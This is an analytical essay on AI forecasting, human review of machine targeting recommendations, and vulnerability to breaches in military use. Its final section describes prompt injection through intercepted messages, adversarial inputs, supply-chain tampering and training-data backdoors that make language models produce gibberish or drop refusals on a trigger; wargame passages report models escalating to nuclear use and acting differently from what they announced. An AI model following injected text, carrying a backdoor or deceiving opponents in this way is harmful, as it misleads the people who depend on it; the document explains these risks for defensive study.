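Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. According to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the unit was the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and its forecasts concerned the Middle East and Africa. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within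 six months. Experts then established what had happened, and in 94 percent of cases the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that occurred or below 50 percent to one that did not.

Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. An analyst who gives 90 percent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, which breaks down as

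0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency as the probability would score 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 0.182 by separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, a skill called discrimination. They lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration, mostly because they were too cautious. When the researchers used a formula to push the probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

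Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 forecasts for *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well because their questions were easy, as when predicting that a country won't start a war in the next six months. The scoring excluded about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because they had no clear outcome, and about 16 percent of all forecasts because they used words such as "could" that the researchers did not translate into numbers. Counting the latter group as 50 percent raised the score only to 0.097, which is still good. But these results come from one country's analysts, and Barnes had worked in the unit.

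Other human forecasters have done much worse than the Canadian analysts, who explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political experts explained about 20 percent, and the more sophisticated statistical models easily beat them. Human skill also varies and can improve. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reported on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, and training in probability and working in teams were associated with better results. It is therefore fair to compare an autonomous system with a trained team, since a state could assemble one.

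### AI forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Most evidence on AI forecasters comes from Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict public events. Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI programs, or bots, with no human in the loop, so the results measure what the bots do alone. It asks a team of ten "Pros", forecasters selected for their track records, to answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers.

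Until 2026 the Pros won comfortably. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of best bots scored −20.03 against them. The score compares logarithms of probabilities, and −20 means roughly that the Pros gave 22 percent more probability to what happened. In the January to April 2026 tournament, Metaculus measured a gap of only −1.25 on 99 shared questions. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' narrow lead could be luck. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins.

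People did better in the individual results, where nine of the ten Pros beat every bot on total score, though that score also depends on how many questions each participant answered. Combining several bots narrowed the gap, but adding weak ones made the combination worse. The leading bots in early 2026 ran on models that companies have since replaced, so the spring result probably understates what current systems can do.

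In the Metaculus Cup, a separate public competition, bots have risen quickly in the rankings. A system from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants in the summer of 2025, the first bot to reach the top ten, and fourth in the autumn cup that ended in January 2026. These rankings overstate how well bots forecast compared with people, because entrants earn points for forecasting early and on every question, which is easy for a bot, while most of the people are amateurs who answer only a few. In the summer 2025 cup, a simpler bot built by Metaculus finished 37th of 551 overall, but it also finished 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

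*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses from shortly before the spring results, reports scores from ForecastBench, an independent test. In October 2025, the model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, the people with the best records. The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 doesn't show that they were better forecasters, because Brier scores depend on the difficulty of the questions and the analysts answered different ones.

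Some papers claim that AI has already matched superforecasters. Most of them tested models on questions whose outcomes were already known, and the review warns that the answers can leak in through the model's training data or through search results with the wrong date. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak.

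The review also reports that bots sometimes mistook an open question for one already decided and gave a nearly certain answer. A warning system could make the same mistake by treating a report about an invasion exercise as news of an invasion. The review adds that forecasts get worse as a model's training data ages. In one test on past events, performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years, and giving the model current news only partly offset the decline. An agency that dismissed its analysts would therefore still need staff to maintain its models.

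The better bots of autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question, far less than the Pros, who had two days to answer theirs. An agency could ask a bot about every border and every general each morning, which no team of analysts could do.

### Public questions and intelligence questions

Questions in the spring 2026 tournament included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. Many others concerned geopolitics, and some concerned nuclear risks, so public and intelligence questions partly overlap. But they also differ in several ways that could change who forecasts better.

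Metaculus writes questions with exact deadlines and rules for deciding the answer, so the tournament scores don't measure the ability to choose which questions to ask. Analysts often have to do this first. An agency that asked its system every morning about an attack from the north could get good answers and still miss an attack coming by sea.

Tournament bots also have more reliable evidence than intelligence systems often do. They search the news, much of which journalists have already sorted and checked, while an intelligence system may have only three intercepted calls, a blurred image and an informant who has lied before. A government planning an attack also tries hard to hide it, whereas Tesla doesn't normally try to mislead forecasters about its deliveries.

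Some of these differences may favour machines. An analyst can read only a small part of what an agency collects, so a machine's advantage might grow with a million intercepts to read. A machine with access to secret reports might also beat Pros who have only the news. It is unclear which effect is larger, because no government seems to have published a test in which analysts and AI systems forecast the same events from the same secret material.

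Even comparisons among human forecasts have been hard to interpret. One study compared the accuracy of ordinary intelligence reports with that of an internal prediction market, in which American intelligence staff bet on events. The reports rarely gave numbers, so readers had to estimate the probability each one implied. A commentary on that study, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions, and that the readers' personal forecasts after reading the reports were slightly more accurate than the market. The study may therefore have measured the readers' judgment as much as the reports' accuracy. An agency that wants to know whether a machine forecasts more accurately than its analysts first needs those analysts to write down probabilities.

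### How an opponent will respond

An opponent's response is harder to forecast because the opponent is also forecasting. Most of the evidence about machines comes from wargames in which language models play governments. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now long out of date, and the experiment did not measure how well they predicted one another.

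In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London directly measured how well models predict an opponent's moves. Three models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other's move. Payne placed the possible actions on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450.

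| Model | Average forecasting error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% |

The models were often roughly right, but a forecast 200 points too low can mean expecting conventional fighting and getting a nuclear strike. The errors also came at critical moments. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against other models. It won 75 percent of games with a deadline and used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in all of them. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened all-out nuclear attack and won. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding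 a real strike, but still predicted something milder.

The forecasting scores are hard to judge without a simpler baseline to compare them with. If players often repeat their moves, a rule that always predicts the opponent's last move might score quite well. There are also no human scores on the same games, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether a machine predicts responses better than an analyst would.

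There are stronger reasons not to treat the games as forecasts of real crises. The players predicted other models, not people. The rules gave territory to the side that chose the more violent action, and some scenarios included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, so part of the escalation came from the design. The simulation also replaced some moves at random with more violent ones to imitate accidents. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less violent action that the simulation then escalated.

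The outcomes also look unlike history. Battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in 95 percent of the games, and no model made even a minimal concession. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with concessions by both sides. Payne replies that 80 years may be too short a record to show how states behave under enough pressure. That is possible, but it gives reason to doubt every forecast of nuclear crises, including the models'. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the results need calibrating against human behaviour.

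*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that models often answer the same prompt differently. It put 151 scenarios by international relations experts to eight models, varying the countries and wording, and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of prompts. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

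An analyst who reported the result of a single wargame might therefore be reporting chance. Part of the disagreement comes from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that adds randomness to the answers. An agency could get more consistent answers by reducing that randomness or taking the majority of many runs, but those answers could still be wrong. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures what models tend to recommend and cannot measure whether they predict what a real government will do.

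Wargames are still useful to an analyst who wants ideas. If the opponent closes a strait in one run out of fifty, and nobody had considered that possibility, the analyst can look into it. An autonomous system that moves forces according to the most common result is relying on the same games to predict what the opponent will do, which they have not been shown to do.

### Whether more accurate means safer

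Replacing people with a machine that is more accurate on average makes the state safer only if the machine's errors do no more harm than the people's errors did, tests cover the cases that matter most, and opponents keep behaving as they did during the tests.

Some errors can be much worse than others. Suppose that, over the same set of cases, human crews miss 100 hostile vehicles and attack 20 harmless ones, while a machine misses 40 and attacks 40. The machine makes 80 errors and the crews make 120. But if attacking a harmless vehicle is five times as bad as missing a hostile one, the machine's errors do 240 units of harm and the crews' do 200. The machine is safer only if a wrongful attack is less than three times as bad as a miss. Designers can often make a machine more cautious, so that it attacks fewer harmless vehicles and misses more hostile ones. Someone has to decide how bad each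 kind of error is while people can still adjust the system.

When an event is rare, even an accurate warning system can raise many more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a neighbour invades once in 20 years, and a system that reports weekly catches 90 percent of invasions and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet weeks. It would raise about 21 false alarms for each invasion. That may be acceptable if the alarms only wake a commander, but if each one moves troops to the border, the system might cause a war.

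Nobody could be confident that the system's success rate is 90 percent. If the record contains five comparable invasions and the system catches all five, its true success rate could still be as low as about 55 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Engineers can simulate thousands more invasions, but the test results then depend on how realistic the simulations are.

Opponents also learn, so past accuracy is a weaker guide to future accuracy for a system used against an enemy than for one that forecasts the weather. An army that knows drones recognise its launchers will hide them or change their shape, even before it tries more sophisticated ways to defeat the software. GPT-5.2's opponents in Payne's games faced a milder version of this problem, because a changed situation was enough to make a reliable pattern useless.

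Supporters of autonomy reply that all of this applies to people too. Analysts have no more invasions to learn from than machines do. Soldiers under fire misjudge what they see, and commanders act on alarms without considering how rare the threat is. A machine with the same record to work from would have done no worse than the Israeli analysts who, in October 1973, mistook Egypt's preparations to attack for an exercise, partly because earlier preparations had not led to an attack.

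Human weakness is no argument against machines, but it doesn't show that machines are better either. Both need testing on the same cases, which is possible for ordinary forecasts. An agency could have a system forecast in secret alongside its analysts, give both the same evidence and score them afterwards. If the scores varied as they did in the Metaculus tournament, 400 questions would halve the uncertainty left after 99. The Canadian unit produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year, so an agency producing that many would need about two years. In that time it would learn a good deal about how well both forecast elections, arms deals and ceasefires, but there might be no invasions to test them on.

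## How much a human check adds

Armed forces often plan to use people and machines together, with a machine proposing targets and a person approving them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command was using AI to speed up strikes on Iran, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Human approval improves safety only if the person deciding would notice when the machine is wrong.

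### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an officer reviews each launcher that the software finds on the coast road. To catch a mistake, the officer needs enough time, independent information, competence, and the authority to say no.

In some engagements, an officer has only seconds to check a target the software has identified. More time would help little if the officer sees only the image the software used, because whatever fooled the software may also fool the officer. If the software identifies a launcher, for example, a patrol's report that the local farm owns a long trailer would help more than another minute with the image.

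The officer also can't check what the machine leaves out, a problem War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered the options the commander sees. If a warning system shows an analyst 20 of 10,000 intercepted messages, the analyst can dismiss any of the 20 but can't find an important one among the other 9,980.

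A competent checker knows both what a launcher looks like and how the software tends to fail. That knowledge can fade without practice, and working with the software may also distort it. In experiments reported in the 2023 paper *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

An officer with formal authority to refuse a strike may still find it hard to do so. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a colonel, the officer will probably approve some doubtful targets, though fear of blame for a bad strike may make the officer more willing to refuse. It also matters whether the attack goes ahead if the officer does nothing, as it does with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

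### When a second look makes things worse

Even a reviewer who catches most errors may barely reduce the error rate. Suppose a machine recommends 10,000 strikes and 500 of them, or 5 percent, are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, which leaves 200, but also wrongly overrules 3 percent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 285. The error rate falls only to 4.85 percent. If the reviewer wrongly overrules 4 percent of the correct recommendations, the error rate rises to 5.8 percent.

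If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrules, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

A human reviewer lowers the error rate only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrules, and w is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrules. If the machine errs in 5 percent of cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one, and if it errs in 1 percent, more than 99 times. A more accurate machine therefore needs a more discerning reviewer, but people tend to become less careful when a machine is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors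 with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Counting errors is misleading when some do much more harm than others. The next table shows the harm from the same 10,000 recommendations if one kind of error is ten times as bad as the other.

| | Wrong attacks | Correct strikes lost | Harm if a wrong attack is 10 times as bad | Harm if a lost strike is 10 times as bad |
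|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 500 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Reviewer wrongly overrules 3% | 200 | 285 | 2,285 | 3,050 |
| Reviewer wrongly overrules 4% | 200 | 380 | 2,380 | 4,000 |

If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a lost strike, the reviewer more than halves the harm, and would still be worth having even if they wrongly overruled almost 32 percent of correct recommendations. This might be the case when the target is a launcher beside a clinic and will still be there tomorrow. If a lost strike is ten times as bad as a wrong attack, as when a ship fails to shoot at an incoming missile, the same reviewer makes the harm about six times as great.

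### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

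On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying bird images, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

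If so, a human check should help most where people still outperform machines, as soldiers did in the published tests of Project Maven. As machines improve, more tasks may come to resemble the hotel reviews. However, results varied widely between experiments, and the subjects included doctors, students and online workers, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular military task. The experiments also mostly measured overall performance, which is weak evidence of how well a reviewer can prevent a few very harmful mistakes.

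*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants saw partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, randomly correct or incorrect, and could change their answer.

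People with some AI background were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make a reviewer more trusting without making them much better at spotting errors. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on the AI more than automation bias.

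### Experiments with soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 percent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

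The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the cadets had volunteered and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets also responded sensibly to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5 percent of rounds when the description mentioned extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it said testing was still under way.

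The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine more than its record warrants. That figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The number of rounds in the calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

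The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found distrust by a different method. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of its authors, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap closed when the information was more detailed.

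This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine. It doesn't show that they catch its errors, because someone can be suspicious of every recommendation and still be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. Being more willing to approve a recommendation after an explanation also doesn't mean that they judge it better. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

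Other studies suggest that the participants and the task matter a good deal. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people making simulated decisions to kill tended to reverse their identification of a threat when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, no participant who received a robot's moral advice described following it blindly. This evidence is weaker, because people may not notice when a machine influences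 them.

On this evidence, trained soldiers are less likely to rubber-stamp a machine's output than critics often assume. But none of these experiments reproduced weeks of war in which an officer reviews hundreds of targets and superiors want more strikes.

### Four cases

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered it. By his later account, Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, distrusted the new system, and knew that ground radars had detected nothing. His report helped keep the alarm from going further, though he did not control any missiles himself.

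Petrov had a few minutes, a second source of information, technical training and the authority to disagree, so his case shows what a human check can do under those four conditions. It is weak evidence of how well such officers perform in general, because no real attack ever came, and an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right every time.

Human error led the American cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation differed slightly, finding that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. In both accounts, Aegis's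 data was more accurate than the information the crew acted on. The crew had only about seven minutes from the plane's take-off and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Acting alone, Aegis might still have fired, depending on the rules its operators had set.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame both human and machine failures, including errors in automated tracking and identification and a habit of relying on the automatic settings. The Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which draws on a study by the Patriot specialist John Hawley.

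The Army then tried to restore human control by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate step. Before the second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. The added step didn't prevent the accident because the officer either didn't know that the system would fire or had forgotten.

The facts are less certain for Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence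 commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, the commanders made the most important decision when they set that confidence level, before any reviewer saw a name.

A reader of Schneier on Security asked how such hurried approvals fit with the distrust that *Black Box Warfare* found among Israeli soldiers. The reader raised the possibility that soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. Another possible explanation is that an army can press its reviewers to approve faster than they would choose to.

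If the reports are accurate, lack of time only partly excuses the 20-second reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working ten hours a day could complete in 19 days. Some targets might have escaped in the meantime, but an army that plans to strike thousands of people over several months usually has time to spend more than 20 seconds on each.

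### Removing the reviewer

Supporters of autonomy can argue that a weak check is worse than none. It delays the strike and reveals the plan to another person, but prevents few mistakes. It can also give commanders false confidence. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that putting "humans with AI" can conceal failures when decision-makers cannot keep up. A commander might accept a machine with a poor test record because an officer will approve each strike, even if that officer approves nearly everything. Without the officer, the commander would have to decide whether the machine performs well enough to be used alone.

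This argument works for a ship's gun, where holding fire is often the worse error and the machine has a long record in similar conditions. It is less convincing for strikes on land. A reviewer who rarely overrules the machine does little harm. For example, a reviewer who catches only 10 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules 0.1 percent of its correct outputs would still lower a 5 percent error rate to about 4.6 percent. That reduction may be worth a short delay if the errors are deadly.

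A commander also cannot judge from the weakness of reviewers whether the machine is good enough to work alone. The Patriot's automated identification was wrong in 2003, and removing its operators would not have corrected it. The machine is most likely to need correcting in unfamiliar conditions, such as snow or new camouflage, where its test results no longer apply. A person might recognise the problem after the first few strange recommendations and stop the system.

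### Repairing the check

People who want to improve the human check often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised in the 2010s. The United States has not adopted it as a general standard and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" for targeting and stop talking about whether humans are in the loop.

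DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that whether a person is in the loop depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The term "in the loop" also sets no standard for how good the person's involvement must be, and it encourages officials to add someone at the end and ignore the people who designed and tested the system. These criticisms are fair, but "meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate" until someone specifies what control requires.

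ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences would be exempt. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that the benefit of more time levels off after about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task was simpler than judging whether a building is a clinic.

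ARI's five-second minimum seems too short, since ARI itself says that manual control meant little in the Patriot accidents because operators had ten seconds or less. The 20-second reviews reported for Lavender would have met the requirement, at four times the minimum. ARI concedes that its minimum cannot guarantee real oversight and that reviewers also need training and a well-designed display. The proposal's main benefit would be to make the armed forces justify each exception. Limiting the number of approvals per hour would improve review more. An officer who spends five seconds on each target can approve 720 an hour, while a limit of 12 would allow five minutes for each.

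Another proposal is for people to approve a whole mission at once. DiNapoli quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who compared a pilot directing uncrewed aircraft to someone "calling plays" in a football game. On the coast road, approving attacks on 12 launchers separately, at eight seconds each, would allow 96 seconds of thought. A commander could instead spend two hours beforehand with an analyst and a lawyer, deciding which launchers the system may attack, which buildings it may attack near, and when it must break off. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar hope that AI will handle technical details and leave people more time for larger choices, such as how to comply with the law of war.

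*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a commander can be in control without approving each shot, provided the system is reliable and the commander can change its goals. But a commander who approves only the mission cannot take account of an ambulance that arrives an hour later, so this kind of approval suits a deserted airfield better than a busy street.

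Using AI to find targets removes a limit on how many strikes a force can carry out. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. A reviewer who looks only for errors might correctly approve all 50, and the force could then cause far more destruction than before without a single unlawful strike. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical risk and mentions two possible responses. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets.

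Limits on where and how long a system can operate don't depend on anyone's attention. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless vehicles. If the commander restricts it to one stretch of road during a night curfew, when only 300 harmless vehicles pass, it should raise about three false alarms instead of 999. If 30 launchers also move that night, about 91 percent of its alarms will be right, because the commander has chosen a place and time where the base rate is high. But launchers outside the area escape, and an enemy who learns the hours can wait until they end.

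An army can also test its reviewers. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. A targeting staff could mix known errors and known correct targets into its reviewers' work, with a safeguard to prevent real strikes on test targets. Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, and a second officer could settle disagreements. The tests would show how many errors each reviewer catches and how many correct outputs they overrule. If a reviewer catches almost no errors even with enough time and independent information, the army should stop counting that person's approval as a safeguard.

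## Vulnerability to breaches

Testing reviewers with known errors shows how well they catch a machine's ordinary mistakes, but an opponent can cause unusual mistakes and choose when they happen. A breach occurs when an opponent gains influence over what a system perceives, decides or does, or stops it from working. Theft of secrets alone does not count, nor does a system exceeding its authorised scope without an opponent's involvement. An opponent can breach a system without touching its software. If a dummy launcher on the coast road draws a missile, the opponent has influenced what the drone perceived.

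Full autonomy removes people an opponent could have bribed or tricked, but also people who might have noticed something was wrong. It may also replace many different people with many copies of one program, so that a single successful attack reaches every copy.

### Five points of attack

An opponent can forge an order, deceive the system's sensors, corrupt its training data, compromise its software or suppliers, or stop it from working.

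Armed forces guard against forged orders with digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any receiver can check. Stealing the key, or deceiving the person who holds it, is usually easier than breaking the code. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers reached the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent tens of thousands of its modems commands that overwrote part of their memory and cut them off from the network. The commands were legitimate by Viasat's later account, so the modems executed them.

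Systems built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they process orders and evidence as the same kind of text. For example, an invasion-warning system may follow a sentence in an intercepted message that is worded as an instruction. Developers have reduced this vulnerability but have not eliminated it.

Attackers can deceive an autonomous system by manipulating what its sensors detect. Writing in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks recalls experiments from the 2010s in which software classified a slightly altered turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape made a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane. Such alterations need careful preparation, so they rarely arise by chance on an ordinary street. Danks points out that a wartime opponent has the time and skill to prepare them, and that armies most want to send machines to places the opponent controls.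 False satellite-navigation signals are a simpler deception. Ukraine has reportedly used them to send Russian Shahed drones off course, some of them into Belarus, an error that a pilot might have noticed from the landmarks below.

Attackers can corrupt training data by planting examples that train a model to make errors. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A recognition model might work perfectly except that it fails to detect any launcher carrying a certain mark.

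An opponent can also tamper with a system before a military receives it. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded within minutes of one another, because Israel had put explosives in them before delivery. Hezbollah had adopted pagers partly because it thought Israel could track its phones.

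Denial of service means stopping the system from working, and jamming a control link is only one way to do it. An opponent can also use up a battery's missiles with cheap decoys, overload a computer with requests, or deliberately trigger the system's safety rules. If a drone aborts whenever its sensors give conflicting readings, an opponent can stop it by causing a conflict. Autonomy can also keep a system running when its link is lost. The attack on Viasat cut the remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating power automatically.

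People can help either side in each kind of attack.

| Attack | How a person may stop it | How a person may let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Calls headquarters to ask whether the commander meant it | Gives away the key, or believes an impostor |
| Deceptive input | Notices that a picture makes no sense | Believes a decoy that a second sensor would have exposed |
| Corrupted training data | Finds and removes suspicious examples | Adds bad examples while labelling data |
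| Compromised software or supplier | Notices odd behaviour after an update | Installs the tampered update, or did the tampering |
| Denial of service | Carries on with a telephone and a paper map | Stops work after a threat or a bribe |

Full autonomy removes the operators and approvers who might be fooled by an impostor or a decoy, but people still label the training data and write and install the updates.

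### How few poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

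Planting 100 documents in the training text didn't work, but planting 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. An earlier study had assumed an attacker would need 0.1 percent, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

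Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

A backdoor is dangerous to an army that relies on testing because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Even 60,000 test runs would not reveal a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger. Testers would have to guess the trigger or search the model for signs of a backdoor.

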